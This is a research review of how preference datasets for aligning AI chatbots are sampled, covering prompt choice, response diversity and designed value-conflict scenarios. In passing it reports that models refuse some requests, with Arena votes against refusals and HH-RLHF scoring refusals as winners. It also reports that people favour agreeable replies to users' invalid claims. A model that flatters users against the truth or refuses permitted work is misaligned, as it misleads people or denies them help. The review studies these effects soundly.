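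*Off the Record* (Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues, 2006) compared the roll calls in the European Parliament with all its votes over a year. *Is there a selection bias in roll call votes?* (Hix, Noury and Roland, 2018) summarises the differences. Business from four committees made up just over two-thirds of the roll calls but less than a third of all votes. Resolutions that made no law were over three-quarters of the roll calls but less than half of all votes. Some parties, especially the Greens, also asked for roll calls more than others did. A study of every vote in one term of Germany's Bundestag found that votes on prominent topics are more likely to be roll calls, according to the University of Bamberg's *New Article in Legislative Studies Quarterly*.

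These comparisons show that roll calls are not a random sample of votes, but conclusions about party loyalty could still be right, since parties might be equally united in votes without a roll call. Hix and colleagues used a rule change to test this. From 2009 the European Parliament held a roll call on every final vote on a law, while parties still had to request one on amendments. If parties had been requesting roll calls when their members were unusually united, unity on final votes should have fallen relative to unity on amendments after the change.

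On a scale from 0 to 1, average unity rose from 0.782 to 0.793 on final votes and from 0.760 to 0.788 on amendments. Unity on final votes therefore fell by about 0.02 relative to amendments, which is within sampling error. Hix and colleagues concluded that any bias from strategic requests was negligible, but acknowledged that their method could not show how members vote when nobody records it. They noted an exception in Switzerland, where Simon Hug obtained electronic records of votes that were not roll calls and found that parties were, on average, more united in the roll calls.

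The pandemic provided a broader test. While members voted remotely, from May 2020 to March 2022, the European Parliament took nearly every vote by roll call so that members could check that their votes were counted correctly. Broniecki and Høyland's *If all votes were recorded* reports that 97.6% of votes in that period were roll calls, compared with 44.5% in the rest of the term. It uses final votes, which were always roll calls, to control for other changes during the pandemic. It finds that relying on requested roll calls makes votes look closer and members look more loyal than they would if parliament recorded every vote.

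An earlier analysis by the same pair, *When all votes were recorded* (2023), compared the two periods directly and found that average loyalty was slightly *higher* under remote voting, but parties differed widely. Loyalty was 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations lower among the Greens, the Left and the Socialists, and 0.6 higher in the main centre-right group. The pandemic may have changed how parties behaved as well as which votes the record included, so neither analysis settles the matter.

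Counting topics was enough to show that roll calls were unrepresentative, but researchers still disagree about how this affects measures of loyalty. In *Roll-Call Vote Selection*, Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues (2020) catalogued the voting procedures of 145 legislative chambers. They add that the usefulness of a sample of roll calls depends on the population it is meant to represent. Someone who wants to know how parties act in public disputes may need only the roll calls.

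### Which issues pollsters ask about

Research on whether governments do what the public wants may have a similar bias. For example, Gilens asks in *Public Opinion and Democratic Responsiveness* whose wishes policy follows when rich and poor Americans disagree. To compare opinion with policy on an issue, researchers generally need a poll about it, and pollsters ask mostly about prominent issues. Politicians also have most reason to follow the public on those issues, since voters are watching. If they do, studies based on polled issues will overstate how responsive governments are.

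A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose policy follows majority opinion on 70% of prominent issues and 50% of obscure ones. If 90% of polled issues are prominent, a study of them will find that policy follows opinion 68% of the time. But if only 10% of the issues before the legislature are prominent, the true figure is 52%.

To check for this bias, a researcher could draw proposals at random from the legislature's agenda and look for evidence of what the public thought. Many of the proposals would have no poll. On some, most people might have no opinion, so it would make little sense to ask whether policy followed public opinion. This is less of a problem for everyday dilemmas, because people who have never written to a chatbot about flattering a friend may still have firm views on it.

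### From life to the dataset

The selection of prompts can be modelled in the same way. Let $f_i$ be how often situations of type $i$ occur, and $w_i$ the chance that someone who meets one writes it up as a prompt. The share of type $i$ in the dataset is then

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{f_i\,w_i}{\sum_j f_j\,w_j}$$

The following numbers are invented. Out of 10,010 situations that involve a conflict of values, 10 are striking, such as finding out that a colleague has faked the results of a safety test. The other 10,000 are everyday dilemmas. People write up 20% of the striking situations and 0.01% of the everyday ones:

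| | Striking | Everyday |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chance of being written up | 20% | 0.01% |
| Expected prompts | 2 | 1 |
| Share of life | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of the dataset | 67% | 33% |

Striking situations make up about a thousandth of life but two-thirds of the data. Nobody in the example lied or judged carelessly, and adding more authors with the same habits would not change these proportions.

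The result depends heavily on the ratio between the two chances. The odds of a striking prompt in the dataset equal the odds of a striking situation in life multiplied by that ratio. In the example, the odds in life are 1 to 1,000 and the ratio is 2,000, so the odds in the dataset are 2 to 1. If people wrote up 1% of everyday dilemmas, the ratio would be only 20. The dataset would then contain 2 striking prompts for every 100 everyday ones, so the striking ones would still be heavily overrepresented but make up just 2% of the data. Critics who say that striking situations crowd out everyday ones are therefore right only if the ratio is very large.

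Researchers can't work out the ratio from a dataset's contents alone. If two-thirds of the prompts are striking, the people who wrote them could be ignoring everyday dilemmas or could lead unusually eventful lives. To tell which, researchers need a separate estimate of how often each kind of situation occurs, which Brunswik's random interruptions would provide.

People might rarely write prompts about everyday dilemmas for several reasons. Someone who praises a friend's bad novel may not notice that she has put kindness ahead of honesty. She may notice but decide in a second, or she may think the dilemma too trivial for a chatbot. These reasons are conjectures, and finding out whether prompt writers do favor striking subjects would require studying the prompts.

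### When a skewed mix gives a wrong answer

Suppose the dataset overrepresents striking situations as badly as in the example. Whether this distorts an estimate of how much people value honesty depends on whether they treat honesty differently in the two kinds of situation. Let $\pi$ be the share of striking situations in life and $q$ their share in the dataset. If the honest response wins a fraction $\mu_S$ of comparisons in striking situations and $\mu_E$ in everyday ones, the error in the overall win rate is

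$$\text{error} = (q - \pi)(\mu_S - \mu_E)$$

The error is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose the shares are those in the example, and the honest response wins 40% of the time in striking situations and 60% in everyday ones. The dataset's overall win rate would be about 47%, while the correct figure for life as a whole would be about 60%, so the researcher would wrongly report that most choices go against honesty. If the two win rates differed by only 2 points, the error would be about 1.3 points, too small to matter for most purposes. Broniecki and Høyland's result resembles the first case, and Hix and colleagues' result resembles the second.

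The formula also needs some comparisons from everyday situations. If modesty conflicted with other values only in everyday dilemmas, and nobody wrote a prompt about one, the weight on modesty would be undefined. Reweighting, which counts some comparisons more than others to correct the mix, could not help because there would be no such comparisons to count. This version of the argument doesn't depend on preferences differing between topics, but it requires critics to name a value that is absent from the data, not just rare.

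Free choice of prompt could also distort the results within a single topic. People who are certain that a friend deserves the truth will tell her without consulting a chatbot. The prompts may therefore come mostly from people who are torn, and their recorded choices could split almost evenly even if most of the population favors frankness. Correcting the mix of topics would not remove this error, because it comes from who is judging each topic. A researcher could test for it by showing the same prompts to people who hadn't written them.

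The formulas are theoretical and hold whatever prompts people write. The critics' conclusion also requires data on how often each kind of situation arises, how likely people are to write a prompt about it, and how much preferences differ between the situations that datasets cover and those they miss. Surveys of the prompts people write can provide only some of this data, because they contain no choices about prompts that nobody wrote.

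Critics also have to defend the mix of prompts they would use instead. A dataset that matched life in the example would have 1,000 everyday dilemmas for every striking situation, although a chatbot's advice about a faked safety test could matter far more than its advice about a novel. Messick wants the choice of tasks to reflect their importance in the domain, but notes that importance can mean either what people do most or what distinguishes experts, and these usually call for different tasks. Mats Björkman, a later critic of Brunswik, proposed deliberately biasing samples towards whatever matters most for getting by in the real world. On that view, some overrepresentation of striking situations would be desirable, and the critics' complaint would apply only to prompt writers who include too many of them or choose unimportant ones.

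## The case that the responses on offer matter more than the prompts

The values a comparison can reveal depend on the responses as well as the prompt, although both sides of the argument over free choice assume that the prompt largely decides them. If two responses to a prompt about a friend's bad novel are equally frank, choosing between them reveals nothing about honesty. A prompt about skipping a workout can reveal how much people value discipline if one response urges effort and the other urges rest. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, argue that developers have paid too little attention to the responses, which tend to be similar unless someone asks the language model to vary them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a dataset can have varied participants and still offer them a narrow range of opinions.

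### Everyday prompts with contrasting responses

Zhang and colleagues compiled 60 prompts that resemble ordinary chatbot use, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." For each prompt, they had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B draft responses reflecting different values, then hand-picked two that leaned in opposite directions and one that was balanced. The fourth response was the model's default answer, written with no instructions about values.

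For 70% of the prompts, the responses differed on one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, an international study. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family ties and deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual choice). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions). The remaining prompts concerned individualism or gender roles.

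Neither "Help me talk to my mom" nor a question about the greatest basketball player of all time looks like a moral dilemma, but the responses to each express different values. The traditional response to the first says that the user's mother deserves obedience and gratitude, while the secular-rational one suggests treating the conversation as a problem to solve. The basketball question becomes a test of individualism because one response praises Michael Jordan and another praises great teams.

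The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favorite response to each. The researchers scored a choice 1 if it was secular-rational, 0 if it was traditional and 0.5 if it was balanced, scored the other dimension in the same way, and averaged each person's scores. People's scores varied widely within every country, which suggests that mundane prompts can reveal values if the responses differ on those values.

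However, the five countries looked much alike, even though Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey. That survey includes questions about God, abortion and national pride, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the countries looked similar because the study's prompts were everyday and non-political. If they are right, the subject of a prompt affects what people reveal even when the responses span the same dimension.

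Responses to a mundane prompt also can't express every value. For each prompt, the researchers tried responses on all four dimensions and looked for one where the responses were clearly distinct and equally plausible. Someone trying to measure loyalty might find no plausible way to work it into an answer about the Normans.

### How similar the models' answers were

The researchers then collected ordinary answers to the same prompts from 21 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response and judged which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. Its judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 80% to 84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88% to 91% on the survival dimension.

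In English, almost all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The scores were a little more spread out in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The language a user writes in is part of the prompt, so the prompt can change which values the available responses express.

The English responses matched only 41% of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated this figure by taking the lowest score any model received on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is based on people's average leanings, so it doesn't mean the other 59% disliked the models' answers.

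Americans picked the default answer 61% of the time, and even in India, where it was least popular, people picked it 35% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four options. This is a fair reason, but the exclusion also removes evidence that many people like how models already answer. When the default was included, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

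The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. If the two dimensions had equal shares of the prompts, a typical American saw about seven prompts on each and had about three choices left after the defaults were excluded. Even if everyone had identical tastes and picked each of the three hand-chosen responses a third of the time, averages of three choices would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the variation among people is therefore chance, and the 41% might well change with a longer questionnaire.

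### Asking one model for diverse responses

The argument about preference datasets depends less on the 41% than on how often the candidate responses to a prompt express different values. Developers usually produce these responses by temperature sampling, which means running a model several times independently with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage as the share of four-response sets with at least one response favoring a given value. Across models, coverage averaged 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. More randomness didn't reliably raise coverage, since different words can express the same values.

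If each response independently has the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage with four responses implies a chance of about 4%. A developer would then need about 23 responses per prompt to reach 60% coverage, far more than a person would want to read.

Negatively correlated sampling makes a response less likely if the set already contains a similar one. To do this, the researchers had one model write all four responses at once and told it to make them "represent diverse values", without naming any. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

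Suppose a user writes, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" In four separate runs, GPT-4o began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four responses together, one warned that chatting might be another way to delay, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. Choosing between those two means weighing diligence against leisure, even though the prompt is the same.

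### Training on the same prompts with different responses

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on human-written prompts. They took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and built three datasets that differed only in the responses. One used responses from separate runs of Llama 3.3 70B, another used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used sets of responses that Llama generated together in a single run.

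GPT-4o chose between these responses instead of humans. It simulated a person with one fixed value and always picked, for instance, the most traditional response. The researchers used four methods to adapt two Llama models to these choices, then had GPT-4o compare each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model was no more traditional than before. The table gives results for the smaller model after direct preference optimisation, a method that moves a model towards chosen responses and away from rejected ones without a separate reward model.

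| Value the judge favored | One model, separate runs | 21 models, separate runs | One model, responses written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Drawing on 21 models helped much less than asking one model for diverse responses. But diverse responses did not always help. When the researchers showed the smaller model examples of survival-minded choices without training it, the diverse responses gave a win rate of 43%, below the 49% from PRISM's original responses.

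This experiment is the strongest evidence for the view, because the prompts and the rule for choosing stayed the same while the responses changed. The same judge chose the responses and graded the results, and its accuracy against hand labels was 86% on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. But if the judge was wrong about what counts as "traditional", the error would affect all three datasets, so it can't easily explain why the models learned so much more from one of them. A more serious worry is that responses written to be diverse may state their values outright, which could make them easier to judge. One of Llama's began "As someone who values productivity".

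The experiment also doesn't show how much the prompts matter, because they all came from PRISM, where participants were often invited to discuss their values or a controversial topic. Zhang and colleagues concede that their case for the new method is weaker than their case against the old one, because they tested the new method on only two dimensions.

### The Community Alignment dataset

The first version of Community Alignment had almost 200,000 comparisons made by people. A second round of collection brought the total to 233,319, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Llama 3.3 70B generated all the responses, and annotators saw four in each turn. In the first turn of a conversation, the model wrote three of them together and the fourth was a default answer. In later turns, it wrote all four together.

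Annotators began with fixed prompts and then wrote their own. The fixed prompts let researchers see how far people disagree about the same question, and the annotators' prompts add uses that researchers hadn't listed. Llama drafted the fixed prompts under instructions to avoid subjects such as politics, health and human rights. These prompts are requests for things like travel plans, product recommendations and career advice. More sensitive subjects had to come from the annotators, who also wrote every follow-up message, even in conversations that opened with a fixed prompt.

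*PLURAL* (2026), which presents another international dataset, uses Community Alignment for comparison but leaves out that dataset's fixed prompts because they may not contain clear value signals. The YouGov survey is evidence against that concern, though the researchers picked its responses by hand.

### Finding the contrasts in a dataset

Researchers can easily check whether a dataset covers a value if they already know which value to look for. Movva and colleagues, including Smitha Milli, who also co-wrote the Community Alignment study, devised a method that finds a dataset's contrasts without a list of values to look for. They applied it to seven datasets after removing non-English prompts and questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems.

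The method starts with an embedding model, which turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's describes how the two differ, but people can't read the result. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few features. It learns 32 features for the whole dataset and uses about four for any one pair. Because it uses so few, it tends to learn contrasts that recur across many pairs, such as a formal tone against a casual one. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of it and negative if B does.

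A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference. Another model uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the labels don't match the feature's values. The remaining features are the dataset's measurable preferences.

To find the expressed preferences, the researchers fit the length-corrected logistic choice model to each feature and report the result as a change in win rate. These results are correlations, so a feature that predicts choices may not have caused them.

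The features predicted people's choices better than chance, with an average improvement about two-thirds as large as a trained reward model's. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the method misses much of what mattered to HH-RLHF's workers. The researchers also compared the features with reasons that Community Alignment's annotators wrote for their choices. At least one of a pair's active features matched the stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

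Community Alignment was built to expose differences in values, but its annotators disagreed most strongly about formatting. Most preferred lists, while an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Accounting for each person's preference between the two slightly improved predictions of their other choices.

### One invitation, two sets of contrasts

Although Community Alignment borrowed PRISM's invitation to write about values, Movva and colleagues found that responses varied in different ways in the two datasets. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. On abortion, for example, one response might give information while another declined to discuss it. Community Alignment's responses differed more in the content of their advice, such as practical steps versus a change of mindset, or optimism versus criticism. The researchers think this is probably because the two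 projects generated their responses differently.

The training experiment makes that explanation plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways as well:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Participants' own, under three different invitations | Fixed prompts that avoid politics, and annotators' own |
| Opening responses | Separate runs of 21 models | Three written together by one model, plus a default |
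| Later responses | Separate runs of the model that won the opening turn | Four written together by the same model |
| Form of judgment | A score from 1 to 100 for each response | A single favorite out of four |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |

Users were invited to discuss values in only part of each dataset. Models are more likely to decline a question about abortion than one about travel plans, so the prompts alone could produce some of the contrast. One of PRISM's features is whether a response gives substantive information about Israel and Palestine, and responses to a request for a packing list are very unlikely to differ on that. The form of judgment also matters. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that nobody can tell how Community Alignment's annotators ranked the three responses they didn't choose.

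*MixDPO* (2026) compares training methods on PRISM, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF. It attributes differences in the variety of preferences to the annotators and to the values that the prompts bring out, rather than to the responses.

Prompts also differ in how much disagreement they allow, even when responses are generated the same way. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) generated five responses to each prompt from Chatbot Arena and another collection, then scored how strongly preferences between them varied. Scores ranged from near zero to the maximum of 0.25. Asking for diverse responses might raise the lowest scores, but with ordinary sampling the choice of prompt clearly matters.

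### Preferences that reverse

Across datasets, people generally favor direct answers and prefer headings and lists to plain prose. To compare other preferences, Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same 12 features in 10,000 examples from each of five datasets. Several features made a response more likely to win in some datasets and less likely in others. Giving a flippant joke instead of advice raised a response's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena's visitors liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any of the other features. Reddit users favored responses that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators disfavored them.

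The reversal on refusals was especially large. In Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, whereas in HH-RLHF, *engaging* with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points.

Arena and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts, responses, judges and the question put to the judges, and the reversal doesn't show which of these differences caused it. It therefore doesn't establish that Arena's visitors value safety less than HH-RLHF's workers. The Arena pairs in which this feature was strongest include requests for sexual or disturbing stories, where one response complied and the other refused. The visitors who voted had written those requests, so they probably wanted the story, though other people might have preferred the refusal. When HH-RLHF's workers made harmful requests, they had to identify the more harmful response, and the dataset counts the other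 response as the winner. A worker could therefore give a refusal the win without wanting to receive one.

Whatever the cause, the votes affect what models learn. When the researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (guessing would give 25%). Its other abilities did not get worse. The same change moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points on a leaderboard calculated from Arena votes.

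Agreement with the user shows a similar reversal. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response to the less agreeable one. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, people preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often in Arena, but 2.3 points less often in Community Alignment. They note that such results depend on who judges, which examples the judges see and what they are asked to do.

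Their overall figures illustrate why measurable and expressed preferences need separate treatment:

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Advantage of agreement (points) | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
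| Win rate of the more agreeable response when the two differed | 59% | 59% | 52% |

The last row follows from the others. Among pairs whose responses differ in agreeableness, HH-RLHF's workers and Arena's visitors like agreement equally. The workers seem to like it more across all pairs because they met that choice more often. Community Alignment's figure is lower even among the pairs that differ, so its judges, prompts or task must also differ in some way. Most of its pairs contained two equally agreeable responses, which shows that responses written for diverse values can still be alike in other respects.

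### When the prompt sets the sign of a value

In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues looked at the response pairs and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and a response told them to put sustainability first and rent or buy second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about renewable-powered hosting. The lower win rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators were hostile to environmental protection, and most of those who gave a political position were centrist or left-leaning.

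Negatively correlated sampling probably contributes to this problem. A model told to express diverse values will sometimes bring in a value that is irrelevant to the prompt. People can then reject the response for being off topic, and the regression counts the rejection as evidence that they dislike the value.

Suppose sustainability is relevant to a share $\rho$ of the prompts. If it changes the win rate by $a$ where it is relevant and by $b$ where it isn't, the average effect is

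$$\rho a + (1-\rho)b$$

Suppose judges favor sustainable advice by 20 points when it is relevant and penalize it by 40 when it isn't. If it is relevant to 10% of the prompts, the average effect is −34 points. If it is relevant to 90%, the average is +14. In both cases the judges have the same values and the responses differ on sustainability, but the mix of prompts determines whether the judges appear to favor or oppose it.

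Irrelevance may not explain the whole penalty. The researchers read examples but did not measure how often sustainability was relevant. One example is about the growth of remote work, and a reasonable answer could mention lower emissions from commuting. The size of the penalty also varied significantly with annotators' country and politics, which suggests that their values played some part. The researchers' estimates imply that about one annotator in ten favored sustainable suggestions, even on these prompts.

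A similar doubt applies to religion, the subject of Zhang and colleagues' example of a grieving user. In Community Alignment, responses that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details did 25 points worse. But because those responses also lacked practical help, people who rejected them may only have wanted instructions. A comparison can measure a value only if the responses differ on that value and are about equally useful.

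### Varying prompts and responses separately

An experiment could separate these causes by varying the prompts and the responses independently. Researchers can't attach the same responses to different prompts, because advice about a novel doesn't answer a question about a website. They can, however, cross two sources of prompts with two ways of generating responses, using one model throughout:

| | Responses from separate runs | Responses written together to differ |
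|---|---|---|
| User-written prompts | PRISM prompts, ordinary responses | PRISM prompts, diverse responses |
| Designed everyday prompts | Community Alignment's fixed prompts, ordinary responses | Community Alignment's fixed prompts, diverse responses |

A single pool of people would judge pairs drawn at random from all four cells, choosing the response in each pair they would rather receive. Before anyone voted, the researchers would count how many pairs in each cell differed on honesty, kindness and other chosen values. If the responses matter more, that count should rise sharply from the left column to the right and differ little between the rows. If the prompts matter more, the count should differ more between the rows than between the columns. Diverse responses might also help with only one kind of prompt, and then ranking the two causes would make little sense.

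The votes would then show whether the estimated weight on each value changes between cells. Separate raters should mark whether the value is relevant to each prompt, so the researchers don't mistake dislike of irrelevant advice for dislike of the value itself.

With win rates near 50%, researchers would need about 400 independent pairs that differ on the value in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two cells. They would need about 800 such pairs per cell to detect a 10-point difference between the rows in the *effect* of diverse responses. If only 5% of the pairs in a cell differ on honesty, getting 800 would require collecting 16,000 comparisons in that cell, spread over many prompts.

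Analysts could make part of this comparison with the existing Community Alignment data. The same annotators judged responses to fixed prompts and to their own, and the same model generated the opening responses in the same way for both. A difference between the two sets of choices therefore couldn't come from who the annotators were or how the responses were generated. It could still come from the order of the tasks, since the fixed prompts came first, or from people judging differently when they wrote the prompt themselves.

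## The case for designing prompts to cover chosen values

When people choose their own topics and models answer without guidance, nobody controls which values conflict or how often. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports how often conflicts occur in two preference datasets, the harmful-request part of HH-RLHF and a safety dataset from Peking University. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one better followed each of 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, or whether neither did. At least two principles favored opposite responses in only 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, the principles agreed or none favored a response, so people's choices could not show which principle they would give up.

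Twenty-one principles make 210 pairs. If a dataset has 10,000 comparisons and each conflict involves only two principles, each pair would conflict 7 to 10 times on average. That is far short of the roughly 100 comparisons needed to tell a 60% win rate from an even split. Several principles can conflict in one comparison, so the real average would be higher, but some pairs would probably still conflict much less often than others.

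Researchers can instead choose the values first, then write prompts and responses that set each value against every other a known number of times. They then know before anyone votes how precisely they can estimate each weight, and the prompts cover every conflict on the list, including any that users would not have thought to raise. Everyone also faces the same conflicts, which makes people easier to compare. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how talking with a chatbot affects people's values, used shared dilemmas because participants' own dilemmas would have carried personal stakes that the researchers could not equalise.

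Designed prompts can also force a choice between principles, which the Polis votes behind Collective Constitutional AI did not do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people may endorse a principle such as "respect autonomy" without having seriously considered it, and suggests using forced trade-offs to check whether such endorsements predict their judgments in concrete cases.

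### Making every value meet every other

Each of $n$ values can meet $n-1$ others, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice. The number of pairs is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

| Values on the list | Pairs | Comparisons needed at 100 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 45 | 4,500 |
| 16 | 120 | 12,000 |
| 301 | 45,150 | about 4.5 million |
| 3,307 | 5,466,471 | about 547 million |

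For each pair of values, someone writes a scenario with two options, one for each value. For honesty and kindness, the scenario could be the friend's bad novel. Rewording the scenario several times and showing the options in both orders guards against choices that depend on one phrase or on which option comes first. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the choices into a ranking, with a score for each value instead of each response.

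Having equal numbers of prompts for each pair of values matters because a value's overall win rate depends on which values it conflicts with most often. Suppose honesty wins 80% of 900 conflicts with ambition but only 20% of 100 conflicts with kindness. Its overall win rate is 74%, but it would be 50% if the two conflicts were equally common.

Bradley-Terry scores account for the strength of each value's rivals, but they assume all values fit on one scale. If people favor honesty over kindness 62% of the time, and kindness over loyalty 62% of the time, the model predicts they will favor honesty over loyalty 73% of the time. The actual rate could be lower, since loyalty might matter more to them when it conflicts with honesty than when it conflicts with kindness. To find out, a researcher needs enough direct comparisons of honesty with loyalty, which a full pairwise design provides.

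Some researchers save work by dropping pairs of values that, in theory, don't conflict. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) started from the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle with compatible values side by side. They kept 12 of the 45 pairs and wrote three scenarios for each, set in public, professional and personal life. Ten language models answered the resulting questions. This shortcut can miss real conflicts if the theory is wrong or incomplete. For example, a parent torn between religious custom and a child's happiness faces a conflict between tradition and benevolence, a pair that isn't among the 12.

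### Ten conflicts put to 1,649 people

Most of these designs have been used only to measure language models, whose choices don't show what people value. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) had 1,649 US participants judge all ten pairs of five values, with one scenario per pair. Participants saw each scenario twice, with the options in opposite orders. The median participant took about 14 minutes.

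In one scenario, a user with little savings and no new job has had a bad day at work and wants help writing a letter to resign immediately. In the option the researchers labelled helpfulness, the AI first takes the user through savings, job prospects and health insurance, then helps write whatever the user decides. In the option they labelled autonomy, it writes the letter as requested.

A value won a pair only if the participant chose it both times, which happened in about 79% of cases. When participants switched, they spent nine seconds longer on the pair, which suggests that they were undecided rather than careless, so a switch works much like a tie.

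The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models and kept the 23 models that answered consistently enough:

| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 |

No model ranked autonomy or helpfulness first, but 37% of the participants did, so the models' choices would have been a poor substitute for people's.

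The individual rankings are less reliable than the percentages make them look. A typical participant had about eight decided pairs, so one win was worth about 0.13 on a scale where a person's five scores add up to 1. Among people whose top value was safety, it led the next value by an average of 0.08, less than one win was worth, so changing a single answer could have changed many people's top value.

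The other weakness is that each pair of values had only one scenario, which adding participants would not fix. If win rates vary between situations with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for each pair stays near 20 points. The models saw 21 wordings of each scenario, but these all described the same situation. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses 20 to 50 different requests for each of ten pairs of values, which would cut the error to between 3 and 4.5 points, though only models answered them. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) covers a range of settings by crossing 56 values, each in an agreeing and a disagreeing version, with 132 combinations of country and topic. That makes 14,784 cases, again for models.

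### Scenarios written by language models

Few research teams could write thousands of dilemmas by hand, so researchers turned to language models. An early example, *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), gave GPT-4 a series of everyday actions and had it write a dilemma around each one, describe what could go wrong with either choice, and name the values at stake. In one dilemma, a dinner guest must decide whether to eat a dish she dislikes, which sets honesty against care for the friend who cooked it. GPT-4 wrote over 50,000 dilemmas, from which the researchers sampled 80 on each of 17 topics, or 1,360 in total. They then had six language models make the choices.

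This procedure balanced the topics but not the values, because GPT-4 named the values only after it had written the dilemmas. Truthfulness accounted for more than half of the total when the researchers sorted the values under Aristotle's virtues, and no values fell under surprise or awe when they used a standard list of emotions. They attributed the imbalance to GPT-4's own leanings. A dataset can therefore have the same gaps as a collection of user-written prompts even when researchers control every step.

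Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from pairs of values instead. They wanted to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. From 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, they drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write a user request for each. They then added two versions of each request in which the user already leans towards one of the values. In one request, a user who presents to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph without caveats promising that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

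Twelve models answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favored each of the two values. Most of the models disagreed in more than 70,000 scenarios. These disagreements pointed to faults. Where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five violated OpenAI's own specification 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

The list of values is so long that even 150,000 pairs are under 3% of the possible ones. Each value appears in about 90 pairs, enough to estimate how it compares with other values in general but not with any particular one. Three versions of each of the 150,000 requests should have made 450,000, but the final dataset has just over 410,000, partly because the models generating them refused to write about some sensitive subjects. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues note that real biological and chemical dangers are underrepresented for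 this reason, so the gaps are concentrated in certain subjects, as they are when users avoid a subject.

### Who chooses the list of values

A person who cares most about loyalty could not have shown it in the study by Mitic and colleagues, because loyalty wasn't one of the five values. The researchers chose safety, helpfulness and honesty because they extend a standard set of goals for AI models, and added autonomy and equity because governance documents invoke these two most consistently among the other values. They don't call the list complete, and they acknowledge that the share of people whose top value no model puts first depends on which values the list includes.

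Designers can reply that readers can at least criticize a published list. In a collection of user-written prompts, the gaps are harder to see because nobody wrote down what the collection was supposed to contain. But a longer list takes much more work to cover, since doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The list of 3,307 values would also omit any value that users care about but Claude never expressed.

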